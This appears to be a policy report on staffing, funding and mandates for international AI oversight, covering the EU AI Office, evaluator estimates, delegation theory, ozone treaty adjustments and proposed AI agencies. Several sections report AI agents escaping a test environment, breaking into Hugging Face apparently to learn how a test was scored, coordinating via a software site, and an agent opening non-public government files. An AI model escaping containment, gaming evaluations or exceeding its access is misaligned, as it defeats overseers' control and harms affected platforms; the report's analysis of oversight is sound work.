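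Low pay is part of the problem. The EU AI Office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Forty people would cost $4.8 million a year at the top of the office's range and $40 million at $1 million each. The $40 million would take up most of the office's funding, which the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, puts at €46.5 million (about $55 million).

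A body could probably hire good people for much less than $1 million, since some researchers prefer public service. The EU AI Office has recruited from Google, Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. But it can hire only EU citizens, faces pressure to balance nationalities, and takes months to fill a post, so some applicants take other jobs while they wait. According to tportal, the office's AI Safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Its new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in the Commission, but had not worked directly on AI safety.

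The British institute is a useful benchmark. It started with £100 million and, by August 2025, had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and pays more than ordinary civil service posts. In November 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for it, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The EU and British sums may cover different periods, so staff numbers are the safer comparison. The institute's technical staff alone outnumber the EU's entire AI Safety unit by more than two to one, but no law lets the institute demand a model from a developer.

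Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the EU's AI safety and compliance units should together have at least 200 staff. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reported a researcher's estimate that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 staff. In October 2026, Voss said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

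In her reply to Parliament in June, Virkkunen stressed that most of the AI Safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and said that the EU's cybersecurity agency also helped. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about whether the officials understand the technology, but it doesn't show that 40 of them are enough.

### The scientific panel and contractors

The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office a panel of independent scientists, who can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. An alert can lead the Commission to evaluate the model. The UN's AI panel cannot give this kind of warning. The EU planned for 60 members, who serve two-year terms.

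National quotas restricted the choice of experts for the EU's scientific panel. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, complained that member states had demanded at least one expert each and reserved 48 of the 60 seats for people from the EU and four neighbouring countries. Zenner, who works for Voss but wrote in a personal capacity, wanted people who had tested frontier models outside the companies and doubted that every small country had one. The rules allow exceptions where no qualified candidate applies. A global body would probably face stronger demands for national balance, because its members would include many more countries with few AI researchers.

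The office also pays for outside expertise. The Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. The work included biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and software for testing AI agents. Contractors can start sooner than permanent officials and aren't bound by the Commission's pay scales. But the best testing firms may also work for the developers, and the office still needs enough experts of its own to notice a weak test. If it relies on contractors for everything, it may lose their knowledge when their contracts end.

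### Computing, secrecy and speed

Testing AI agents can require a lot of computing, because an agent may work on a single task for hours. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, evaluators run each one ten times to reduce the effect of chance, and each run costs $50. The test would cost $100,000, or $500,000 if evaluators ran it with each of five sets of tools, and that would cover only one model and one type of risk. An international body would have difficulty covering these costs from an annual budget fixed well in advance, because they depend on how many models companies release and how long their agents can work.

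Evaluators also need somewhere to run the model. If they use the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the test questions and could train later models to answer them. Using their own servers avoids this but requires a copy of the model, which criminals and governments would want to steal. The Commission says it is building secure test environments so that it can examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

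An international body would have an additional problem, because a developer's government might not trust staff from other countries. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. A similar order could stop an international team in the middle of an evaluation, even if the developer wanted to help. Access agreements would therefore need the consent of both the developer and its government.

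An international body would need to finish its analysis while the results can still affect a decision. If a company plans to release a model in five weeks, a four-week evaluation may give it time to fix a serious fault, while a four-month evaluation would end after people had started using the model. The AI Office hasn't yet worked at that speed. OpenAI's agents broke out in mid-July, the office sent its first requests in late August, and it was asking follow-up questions in November. Some of this delay is unavoidable because companies need time to answer and have a right to defend themselves. Virkkunen said that advanced models are getting harder to evaluate, and that evaluating them requires talent, expertise and time.

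The office also does some strategic analysis. In November it presented its advisory forum with a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. If the analysts have to spend their time drafting legal questions, enforcement could easily crowd out this work, much as speechwriting did at the UN's ORCI.

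### Who could investigate the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Both companies are American, so American authorities had the clearest power to compel evidence. The EU could question OpenAI because the company sells models in Europe, but the UN's AI panel had no power to investigate.

The EU may not have power over the test itself, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as one that would show whether the law covers models that escape. Constantin reported that lawyers think the exemption puts such testing outside the EU's powers.

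The Commission could plausibly reply that the Act also requires developers to assess risks that arise from a model's development, and that the exemption excludes tests "in real world conditions". The second argument is weaker, because an accidental escape isn't obviously a test of that kind. Much may depend on whether the model was already for sale. Stan described one of the two models as OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was offering it in Europe at the time, the Commission could argue that the developer's duties already applied. That would be harder to argue for a model that no customer had yet used, even though it could do just as much damage.

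METR had no legal powers, but with OpenAI's cooperation it studied evidence from inside the company, including the agents' behaviour, messages and written reasoning. In July Stan had reported that the agents broke in to cheat on a test. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The explanation affects the remedy, because a company worried about stolen answers would guard them more closely, while one that accepted METR's explanation might also change what it tells agents about scoring.

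METR depended on OpenAI for this material and could not compel it to supply more. An outside investigator in that position can report what the records contain but has trouble proving they are complete.

An international unit could have learned much without OpenAI's consent. Hugging Face could have shown investigators when the agents entered, what they accessed and which weaknesses they used. Other platforms might have helped too, since the Commission had heard that agents used RubyGems, a site for software developers, to communicate before the break-in. Australia's government carried out an investigation of this sort after an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government health statistics website, and found that the agent had not obtained sensitive personal data.

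Evidence from victims can show how an attack happened and what it damaged. It usually can't show what instructions the developer gave, whether employees missed earlier warnings, or what text the agents wrote while choosing their next step. It also can't show attempts that failed inside the company. A unit with only this evidence could have warned other websites within days, but could not have predicted with much confidence whether the same thing would happen again.

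### National institutes as shared capacity

One way to get more evaluators is to pool those governments already employ. The network of national AI institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU (represented by its AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

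The members have run several joint tests. In the first, institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 to see how differences in their methods changed the results. Later tests covered answers in ten languages and the behaviour of AI agents. This work is useful because governments can't easily compare findings if one institute gives a model ten attempts at a task and another gives it one. The institutes didn't need Meta's permission to test Llama 3.1 because anyone could download it, but a joint test of an unreleased model would require the developer to trust every institute involved.

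Without a treaty, the network can't require a member to share a result or a company to cooperate. A government can also leave or tell its staff to work on something else. The members still have considerable combined expertise. British specialists could provide expertise that the AI Office lacks, helping it evaluate a model that the EU, unlike Britain, has a legal right to examine. The AI Office would first need the legal right to share the company's secrets with them, and Britain would have to spare the staff.

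### How many evaluators would it take?

A rough estimate of the evaluators an international body would need is:

*evaluators = developers × major releases a year × person-weeks per evaluation ÷ working weeks per employee*

An international body would need about 40 evaluators to assess every major release from ten developers. Ten is a reasonable starting figure because the AI Office sent its safety questions to about ten companies. The estimate also assumes that each developer makes four major releases a year, and that each employee works 40 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training. For each release, the body is assumed to assign two specialists to each of the EU's four dangers, plus two engineers, for four weeks, which comes to 40 person-weeks. The calculation is therefore 10 × 4 × 40 ÷ 40 = 40 evaluators.

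| Assumption changed | Calculation | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 4 × 40 ÷ 40 | 40 |
| Developers double to 20 | 20 × 4 × 40 ÷ 40 | 80 |
| Releases double to 8 | 10 × 8 × 40 ÷ 40 | 80 |
| Person-weeks double to 80 | 10 × 4 × 80 ÷ 40 | 80 |
| Working weeks double to 80 | 10 × 4 × 40 ÷ 80 | 20 |

Software that let each evaluator do twice as much would have the same effect as the 80-week working year in the last row. The body would need 320 evaluators if the first three inputs all doubled, and five if they all halved. The estimate is therefore more useful for seeing what drives staffing needs than for setting an exact number.

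The starting figure of 40 evaluators happens to match the size of the EU's entire AI Safety unit, which also has to read documents, question companies and investigate incidents. If every evaluator needs one colleague for that other work, the total rises to 80. Doubling any of the first three inputs brings it to 160, close to what the unit's critics have asked for. That number is plausible if releases are frequent or the tests are long.

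A body staffed for average demand would also have too few evaluators in busy months. Forty evaluators can form four teams of ten if no one is on leave. If six developers released models in the same month, at least two models would have to wait or get a shorter test.

The body could free up staff by evaluating some models less thoroughly, much as nuclear inspectors visit some countries less often. If it spent the full 40 person-weeks on each release from the four most advanced developers and only ten on each release from the other six, the work would fall from 1,600 person-weeks to 880, which 22 evaluators could do. A unit of 40 would then have 18 people left for incidents and company records, but it could easily miss a dangerous ability in a model from one of the other six developers.

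## How wide should a mandate be, and who should be able to change it?

A body with 40 evaluators would have to decide which AI models to examine closely. Its mandate would settle much of this in advance by defining which models it covers, and governments would have to write that definition before anyone knew what next year's models could do. They could choose a narrow definition that is easy to apply or a broad one that could cover unexpected developments. Either way, they would also have to decide who may change the definition later.

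### The case for a narrow mandate

Governments can usually agree on a narrow mandate more easily than on a broad one. Finance ministries can estimate what a narrow mandate will cost, and defence ministries can see that it doesn't cover their own programmes. Excluding military AI probably made the UN's AI panel easier to accept.

However, a narrow mandate may offer too little to many governments. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, but it also helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, which gives countries with no interest in a bomb a reason to support it. A body that only tested frontier models would do little for a country with no AI developers and few data centres. That country might reasonably want training or access to computing in return for its vote, in which case a broader mandate would be easier to agree on.

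Success is also easier to measure when the task is narrow. Officials can count the tonnes of a banned chemical that a country still produces, but nobody has a good way to measure "responsible innovation". However, a body with a narrow task may hit its target without achieving its purpose. If governments asked it to test every model above a certain size, it could do so and claim complete success in a year when a smaller, untested model did the most damage.

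A narrow mandate should also keep staff from taking on too many tasks. António Guterres warned governments in 2025 that the UN risked focusing more on process than results by "spreading our capacities so thin", according to Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025). But having many narrow mandates can also spread staff too thin. The United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025) found that the UN Secretariat receives about 20 per cent of the UN system's resources but houses about 80 per cent of the entities led by assistant secretaries-general or more senior officials. Some activities in the regular budget have as few as three staff. Small offices still need managers, budgets and reports, so giving every new problem its own office can leave fewer people to work on the problems.

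### The case for a broad mandate

Supporters of broad mandates argue that AI changes faster than governments can negotiate. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination noted that the technology moves fast while international law is made relatively slowly, and considered flexible decision-making essential for emergencies and safety. A mandate that covers "serious risks from AI" would not need rewriting each time developers found a new way to build models.

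Governments tend to give bodies with broad mandates very little power, which weakens the case for a broad mandate. They can't foresee where such a mandate will lead, so they limit what the body may do. The UN's AI panel, for example, covers a wide subject but has few powers. A broad mandate also leaves officials with the difficult job of deciding which risks are serious and defending those decisions to companies and governments that disagree.

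The other argument for a broad mandate is that AI risks span several fields. A model that can find flaws in hospital software, for example, concerns health officials, police and cybersecurity agencies, and a body limited to one of these fields might miss part of the problem. More than 40 UN entities belong to the working group that wrote the board's paper on AI, which shows how many think AI is relevant to their work.

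Adding a body with responsibility for everything might not help, because when several offices can claim the same task, each can assume that another is doing it. The United Nations' review found that about half of the mandates cited in the development part of its budget are cited by more than one entity. Governments could instead keep several specialised bodies and require them to share information, although each body would have to recognise which information the others needed.

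These arguments are easier to reconcile if the width of a mandate depends on the power that comes with it. A body that only reviews published research threatens few governments, so its subject can be broad. If a body can demand a company's secrets or stop a product from going on sale, companies need to know in advance whether the rules apply to them, so the mandate should define its reach more tightly. Even a tight definition will eventually need changing, so governments have to decide how far to trust the staff to interpret it.

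### Why governments delegate, and how they keep control

Political scientists describe governments as "principals" and a secretariat as their "agent", terms they borrowed from the economics of employment. Governments delegate to a secretariat because its staff can develop expertise that most foreign ministries lack, settle details that would otherwise need constant negotiation, and act as a neutral referee. Sometimes governments delegate to constrain themselves, because a promise is more believable when somebody else checks it.

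The staff soon know more about the work than the governments do, and they may want different things. Suppose governments tell an AI secretariat to compile reports of serious incidents. Staff who compile them late and carelessly are shirking. If they instead spend the time campaigning for a ban on downloadable models, they are drifting from their instructions, which delegation theorists call "slippage". This would be slippage even if the campaign were a good idea.

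Governments can limit drift by refusing to fund work they dislike. But a cut can also harm useful work, and a government usually needs others to agree to it.

Member states can also choose or remove an organisation's leader. In April 2002 the United States persuaded members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, before his term ended. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. American officials accused him of mismanagement, while Bustani said they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Officials at other organisations could still conclude that they might lose their jobs if they angered a large contributor.

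Reporting is the most routine form of control. In a 1984 study of how the US Congress supervises agencies, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished between "police patrols", in which politicians check regularly for problems, and "fire alarms", in which they wait for outsiders to complain. Fire alarms are less work for politicians, but for AI they would mostly catch inspectors who exceeded their powers, because developers would complain at once. A developer would have every reason to keep quiet about inspectors who were too lenient, and the public might not find out until something went wrong.

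### Organisations that expand their own role

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore (1999, 2004) thought this picture of employers and employees missed much of what international organisations do. In their account, officials have authority because people see them as impartial experts. Officials use this authority to define problems, and governments often accept their definitions. An organisation can therefore change what governments want, as well as depart from what they asked for.

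Governments created the UN's refugee agency, UNHCR, in 1950, mostly to help Europeans displaced by the Second World War and its aftermath, and gave it three years to work. The 1951 refugee treaty covered only people displaced by events before that year. When about 200,000 people fled Hungary in 1956, the agency's lawyers argued that the causes went back to the communist takeover of the late 1940s. The agency then began helping refugees in Africa and Asia, and by 1967 governments had dropped the treaty's cut-off date for new refugees.

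Much of this expansion helped refugees, and governments repeatedly approved it, so it is hard to call it disobedience. Barnett and Finnemore were more worried by the agency's later work returning refugees to their home countries. As this became a central aim, they argue, the agency loosened its idea of a voluntary return. In the mid-1990s it helped send Rohingya refugees from Bangladesh back to Burma in conditions that made their consent doubtful. Barnett and Finnemore call such behaviour "pathology", meaning that an organisation's own rules and culture lead it to undermine its stated goals.

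Their account is a useful warning for AI oversight. Evaluators who spend years testing for one danger may come to equate safety with passing their tests, and governments without their own experts may accept this. However, a few detailed cases can't show how common such failures are across organisations.

### What explains good performance?

*Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall's study of 53 organisations, found that those with more freedom from governments performed better. This is evidence against the view that officials who escape control are the main problem.

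Lall's explanation is that governments are often the ones that depart from the agreed purpose. They share a goal when they create an organisation, but each is later tempted to use the organisation for its own ends, such as steering money to an ally or blocking an unwelcome policy. Officials, by contrast, often need their organisation to succeed if they want more money and influence.

He measured performance with ratings by the British, Australian, Dutch, Swedish and Danish governments. To measure freedom in practice, he asked the head of each organisation whether its staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and prepared the agenda, and how its governing body took decisions. He also calculated how much of its money came from non-government sources. He used the answers and the funding figure to give each organisation a score out of six. He then produced a matching score based only on the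 written rules.

Each additional point of freedom in practice was associated with a performance rating about 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. For freedom on paper, the increase was 0.02, which Lall could not distinguish from zero. The two measures of freedom were only modestly correlated, at 0.35. Governments can apparently promise an organisation independence in its founding treaty and then interfere anyway.

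Two UN food organisations, the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization, illustrate the pattern. They have nearly universal membership, similar governing boards and about 4,000 full-time staff each. In the combined British and Australian ratings of 50 organisations, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average and the Food and Agriculture Organization had the fifth-lowest.

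This is good evidence against assuming that tighter control produces better work, but weaker evidence that freedom causes success, because governments may leave an organisation alone once it is doing well. Lall's model, which also took account of staff numbers, age and field offices, explained about 22 per cent of the differences in average ratings. More than three-quarters of the organisations worked in fields such as development, health, education and humanitarian aid, so the results may not apply to inspectors with access to company secrets.

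Lall attributes an organisation's practical freedom partly to technical work, which would include work on frontier AI, because governments find it hard to interfere with policies they don't fully understand. He also credits alliances with outside groups that can lobby for the organisation and help pay for it. *Dr Ranjit Lall's book proposes new theory*, from the University of Oxford, describes the same argument in his later book. AI overseers would need to be more cautious about such alliances than an aid agency, because their richest potential allies are the companies they would be checking.

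### Who controls earmarked money?

Lall treats non-governmental funding as a source of freedom, but voluntary funding from governments can have the opposite effect. Erin Graham, a political scientist who studies UN funding, argues that earmarking moves decisions from the governing body, where many countries have a say, into private agreements between the secretariat and individual donors. She traces the change to rules from the 1960s that let donors attach conditions to their contributions. Donors did not use those rules heavily until decades later, so few governments noticed at the time how much control they were giving up.

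For example, members of an AI body could vote to make testing for biological risks the top priority. If donors had earmarked four-fifths of the budget for training courses and conferences, the body could spend at most the remaining fifth on that testing. Without changing the mandate, the donors would have decided which parts of it the staff carried out.

The UN system is already in roughly this position. According to the United Nations, voluntary contributions made up about 80 per cent of its funds in 2023, and donors earmarked more than 85 per cent of those contributions. Donors had therefore tied about 68 per cent of all the money to purposes they chose. Governments had promised to channel 30 per cent of voluntary funding through pools shared by several donors, but they channelled less than 10 per cent that way.

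Donors may earmark money because a parliament wants to know exactly what its money bought, or because earmarked money can pay for work that a hostile minority would otherwise block. A reasonable compromise is to fund a mandate's compulsory tasks from assessed contributions and let donors pay for extra ones. Donors could then expand the body's work without choosing which duties it neglects.

### How much influence do small secretariats have?

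*Managers of Global Change* (2009), a study led by Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner, compared nine environmental bureaucracies. It looked for influence on what people know about a problem, on the rules governments negotiate and on what countries are able to do. It found that bodies with similar formal powers differed widely in influence, and that much of the difference came from the problem each body dealt with and from the staff's expertise and leadership.

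The secretariat for the ozone treaties was small but influential. Its staff knew the subject and the negotiators well, and governments trusted them partly because they rarely sought attention. The climate secretariat was larger but had much less freedom to act, because governments expected climate rules to be expensive and so watched its staff closely and discouraged them from taking initiative. The secretariat of the desertification treaty campaigned more openly for its cause, and some donor governments came to see it as partisan.

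An AI secretariat would probably face conditions closer to those of the climate secretariat than the ozone secretariat. Rules on frontier models could cost companies a great deal and affect military power, so governments would have strong reasons to supervise its staff. Nine cases can't establish how much each factor matters, but they suggest that generous formal powers alone would not give such a secretariat influence.

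### Tightening the ozone rules without a new treaty

The ozone treaties also contain one of the best ways to update a mandate. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed that richer countries would halve their use of CFCs, the chemicals most responsible for damaging the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. Scientists soon showed that this was far too little. At a meeting in 1990, governments agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and at another in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

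They could do this quickly because the protocol separates adjustments from amendments. An adjustment tightens the limits on a chemical already on the protocol's list. Panels of scientists and technical experts review the evidence at least every four years and report to the member governments, which try to agree by consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every member, including those that voted against it. In practice, governments have adopted adjustments by consensus.

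Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which takes much longer and binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments first proposed adding HFCs, a group of chemicals that warm the climate, in 2009. They agreed in 2016, and the amendment took effect in 2019.

The division lets experts advise on how fast to tighten existing duties while governments decide which subjects the mandate covers. It also limits the risk a country takes by joining, since other members can tighten its existing duties but can't impose a new subject on it. The OPCW added a function in a less orderly way, through a disputed vote in 2018.

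The Montreal Protocol had advantages that AI governance lacks. Companies could make substitutes for CFCs, governments could measure production in tonnes, and richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones comply. The adjustment procedure helped members respond to good evidence, but it would have helped much less if the evidence had been secret or the substitutes unaffordable.

### Expiry dates and review dates

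A sunset clause ends a mandate on a fixed date unless governments renew it, so opponents can end the mandate by blocking a decision. Russia did this when it vetoed the renewal of the team investigating chemical attacks in Syria. A review clause requires governments to examine the mandate but usually lets it continue if they can't agree, so an outdated task can survive because nobody can assemble a majority to remove it.

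Sunset clauses can also fail because renewal becomes automatic. The General Assembly renewed UNHCR's temporary mandate for decades, usually for five years at a time, before removing the time limit in 2003. The agency was still needed, but the repeated deadlines had done little except create uncertainty.

A time limit is most useful when governments are unsure about a new rule and would refuse to make it permanent. In June 2026 the UN General Assembly changed, for a four-year trial, how the UN credits unspent money to member states, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *UN80*. Governments that doubted the change could accept it knowing that keeping it would require a new decision. For an AI body, a sunset clause could apply to one disputed power, such as the right to test unreleased models, while the body continued. Staff would then have more secure jobs, and the body would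 keep its records and expertise if the power were not renewed.

### How UN mandates accumulate

Most UN mandates have neither kind of clause. In March 2025 Guterres began a reform programme called UN80. The United Nations review came from the part of that programme that examined how governments create and review mandates.

Since 1946 the UN's main political bodies have issued more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements containing instructions. Officials still cite nearly 4,000 of them to justify spending, including about 50 that appear inactive. More than 85 per cent of those cited contain no instructions for review or termination. More than half of the General Assembly resolutions on recurring subjects since 2010 were very similar to earlier versions.

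Funding has not kept pace with the instructions. In 2024 more than 15 per cent of Assembly resolutions ordered new activities "within existing resources", and such resolutions are over four times as common as in 2000. Many of the instructions ask for meetings and reports, on which the Secretariat spent more than $360 million in direct costs in 2024, over 10 per cent of the regular budget. Nearly 65 per cent of that year's reports were downloaded fewer than 2,000 times. Low downloads are a fair reason to ask who needs a report, though they don't prove it is useless, since it may be intended for only a few diplomats.

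An earlier review, begun in 2006, found many of the same problems. It went through mandates one by one, which proved unmanageable. This time Guterres concentrated on the general process. He proposed, among other things, that governments put expiry clauses in new resolutions and either fund any new work they order or remove another task.

Governments answered on 31 March 2026 with resolution 80/251, the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026). They approved it by 168 votes to 4, with Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua and North Korea opposed, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026). They went some way towards what Guterres wanted:

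| Subject | What governments decided |
|---|---|
| Reviews | Put review clauses in all new and renewed mandates, ideally with a cycle of three to five years |
| Expiry | Include retirement clauses only "as appropriate" |
| Money | Fund tasks with clear costs that the UN cannot absorb |
| New proposals | Sponsors supply a short note with aims, timelines and likely costs |
| Old mandates | Remain valid until completed, expired or changed by governments |
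| Exemptions from the review of old mandates | The UN Charter, universal norms, the creation of institutions and continuing political situations that affect peace and security |

In their decision on money, governments promised to pay for work that the UN can't absorb, but they also encouraged the Secretary-General to absorb costs "where appropriate". This leaves a large gap, because a government that wants a new task without paying more for it can still say that existing staff should manage.

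Reviews will take staff time too. To review all 4,000 active texts every four years, officials would have to complete about 1,000 reviews a year, or four every working day. Governments seem aware of this, since they asked for advice on reviewing related mandates together. The Center on International Cooperation already describes UN governance as so congested that the organisation is less able to act.

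Guterres told the Assembly in September that the UN80 Initiative had reached its phase of decisions and implementation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls on states to carry forward UN80 Initiative* (2026). The cuts have moved faster than the decisions about mandates. RTP's *Guterres quer usar tempo restante de mandato para fazer avançar reforma* reported a 21 per cent reduction in Secretariat posts for the year. If the number of active mandates stayed the same, there would be about 27 per cent more mandates per remaining post. The Assembly adopted 317 resolutions in the same session in which it passed the reform, according to Arab News' *As new session opens at UN, outgoing and incoming leaders warn*.

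The working group handling the details has until 30 April 2027 to finish. Guterres is due to give governments a list of inactive, duplicated or completed mandates by the end of December 2026. The UN's AI panel could avoid the review of old mandates because the resolution behind it created an institution. But if the Assembly renews the panel after September 2027, the Assembly's own decision calls for a review clause in the new text.

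### A computing threshold that goes out of date

Suppose governments create a body to test any AI model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. The rule is narrow and clear, so a developer can work out whether it applies before training begins, and the body can estimate how many models it will have to test.

The trouble is that developers keep learning to get the same ability from less computing. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their plausible range was five to 14 months. If a dangerous ability takes 8 × 10²⁵ calculations today, the time until developers can produce it without crossing the threshold is:

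*months = halving time × log₂(computing needed today ÷ threshold)*

The computing needed has to halve three times, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2.

| Halving time | Months until the ability falls to the threshold | Fall in computing needed over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 15 | To about a twelfth |
| 8 months | 24 | To about a fifth |
| 14 months | 42 | To about two-fifths |

These figures are only illustrative, because Epoch AI measured how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may follow a different trend. But even in the slowest case, a threshold that governments could change only by amendment would be outdated before it could be changed, if the amendment took as long as the one on HFCs.

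Governments could write a mandate that covers "any model that poses a serious risk to the public", which would let the body examine a small model that turned out to be unusually good at hacking. But the body might have to test a model to learn whether it had the authority to test it, and the developer could dispute the answer for months. Officials would also have wide discretion over which companies to investigate, which would worry any government that suspected them of favouring its rivals.

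The Montreal approach fits better. The treaty would fix the body's purpose and powers, and members would adjust the threshold on expert advice. Moving it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ would be an adjustment, while extending the body's work to military models would require an amendment. Adjustments would need to be faster than they are for ozone. If members met once a year and each change took effect six months later, the response to new evidence could take 18 months. By then, in the fastest case, the computing needed for a given capability would have fallen to a twelfth of its earlier level.

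Treating governments' silence as approval would save time. Under the main treaty on safety at sea, many technical amendments take effect on a set date unless enough governments object. An AI treaty could let the expert panel's proposed threshold take effect the same way after three months. The EU already has a similar rule, which lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ figure unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can also apply the strict rules to a smaller model that it judges equally capable.

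The voting rule would be harder to settle. In 1987, the Montreal Protocol required the majority approving an adjustment to account for at least half of members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. In 1990, governments replaced this with a requirement for separate majorities of developing and other countries. A similar rule based on computing would probably let the United States block any adjustment on its own, or with very little help, but the United States might refuse to join without one.

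Members would also have to pay for the wider scope. On the earlier estimate, ten developers with four major releases each per year would require 40 evaluators. If a lower threshold brought in 15 more developers with the same number of releases each, the body would need 100 evaluators. Members could require every proposed adjustment to include its staffing cost and approve both in a single vote, which would prevent them from lowering the threshold without funding the extra evaluators.

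## What new international AI bodies are proposed, and could they do the job?

Outside the EU, no international body has the authority to set or adjust a computing threshold for AI developers. Researchers began publishing designs for such a body in 2023. By the autumn of 2026, several heads of government also wanted one, but they described it in much less detail than the researchers had.

### Four institutions instead of one

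In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, divided the work among four possible institutions.

A Commission on Frontier AI would help experts agree on the technology's opportunities and risks, which is roughly the UN panel's job today. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, perhaps as a partnership between governments and companies. An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers and engineers together to work on safety, much as CERN gives physicists a shared laboratory.

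With separate institutions, a government could reject the safety standards and still take part in the science. But the people best able to judge a new model would work for the Safety Project, and the Governance Organisation might have to monitor developers without them. Ho and colleagues left open whether the Governance Organisation would monitor anyone, and they did not work out budgets or staff numbers. They did warn that the Safety Project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, and that those companies might refuse it access for security reasons.

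### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would certify countries rather than companies or models. Auditors would check whether a government's AI rules met international standards and whether its regulator enforced those rules. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling them advanced chips.

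Suppose a country requires outside testing of every frontier model, but its regulator has three employees and has never examined a test. The auditors would refuse to certify the country, and its AI companies would lose foreign customers until the government hired more staff. Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' oversight of airlines, and some countries restrict flights from places with weak oversight.

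The design needs few international staff because it leaves testing to national regulators, many of which don't have anyone who can do it. As an invented example, if 30 countries joined and each was audited every three years, the organisation would carry out ten audits a year. If each audit took five people eight weeks, the organisation would need ten full-time auditors, each working 40 weeks a year. Even if it needed several times that many, it could still be smaller than an organisation that tested every major model itself.

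Trade pressure would also work best on the countries that matter least for frontier AI. A small country could hardly afford to lose the European market. But if the United States stayed out, members would have to block a huge range of American products, and many would probably decide that the ban hurt them more than it hurt the Americans. Customs officers would struggle to tell which goods had relied on AI. Trager and colleagues limited the scheme to civilian AI and did not give it a budget.

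### The agency that the UN's advisers postponed

The UN's High-level Advisory Body considered an international AI agency in its 2024 report but did not recommend creating one yet. It thought governments might need an institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It did not say how serious the risks would have to be or who would decide, and it left decisions about the agency's funding and staff for later.

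The UN advisory board's actual recommendations were milder, and none would involve inspecting developers. The board proposed the panel, the dialogue, a small AI office, a fund, a training network, an exchange for technical standards and a framework for data, according to the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*. Guterres supported all seven.

### A treaty agency with most of the details filled in

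Campaigners have published the most complete design, a draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI. Article III would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to enforce limits on the computing used to train AI, the size of chip clusters and certain kinds of research.

All member states would meet at least once a year, with one vote each, to set policy and adopt the budget. A 15-member Executive Council would supervise the work. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the other ten members would serve two-year terms. Article III gives no member a veto. The Council could approve a challenge inspection by a simple majority, so if all 15 attended, eight members could send inspectors into China or the United States over the objections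 of both.

Members would fund the regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale derived from the UN's, and could make voluntary contributions for safety research and for training and other help to member states. This separation keeps donors' priorities from influencing inspections. The secretariat would start with seven divisions, including ones for tracking chips, checking how they are used, consolidating information and reviewing technical matters. The agency would therefore have its own analysts, although Article III gives no figure for staff or funding.

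The agency could change its technical limits quickly. If its analysts discovered that developers could now reach a dangerous ability with a tenth of the computing power, the director-general could lower the threshold that day, provided that waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Members would have 24 hours to seek consensus and would then vote, and a majority of those present and voting could keep the change. Under a procedure like the one for ozone, the same change could take 18 months.

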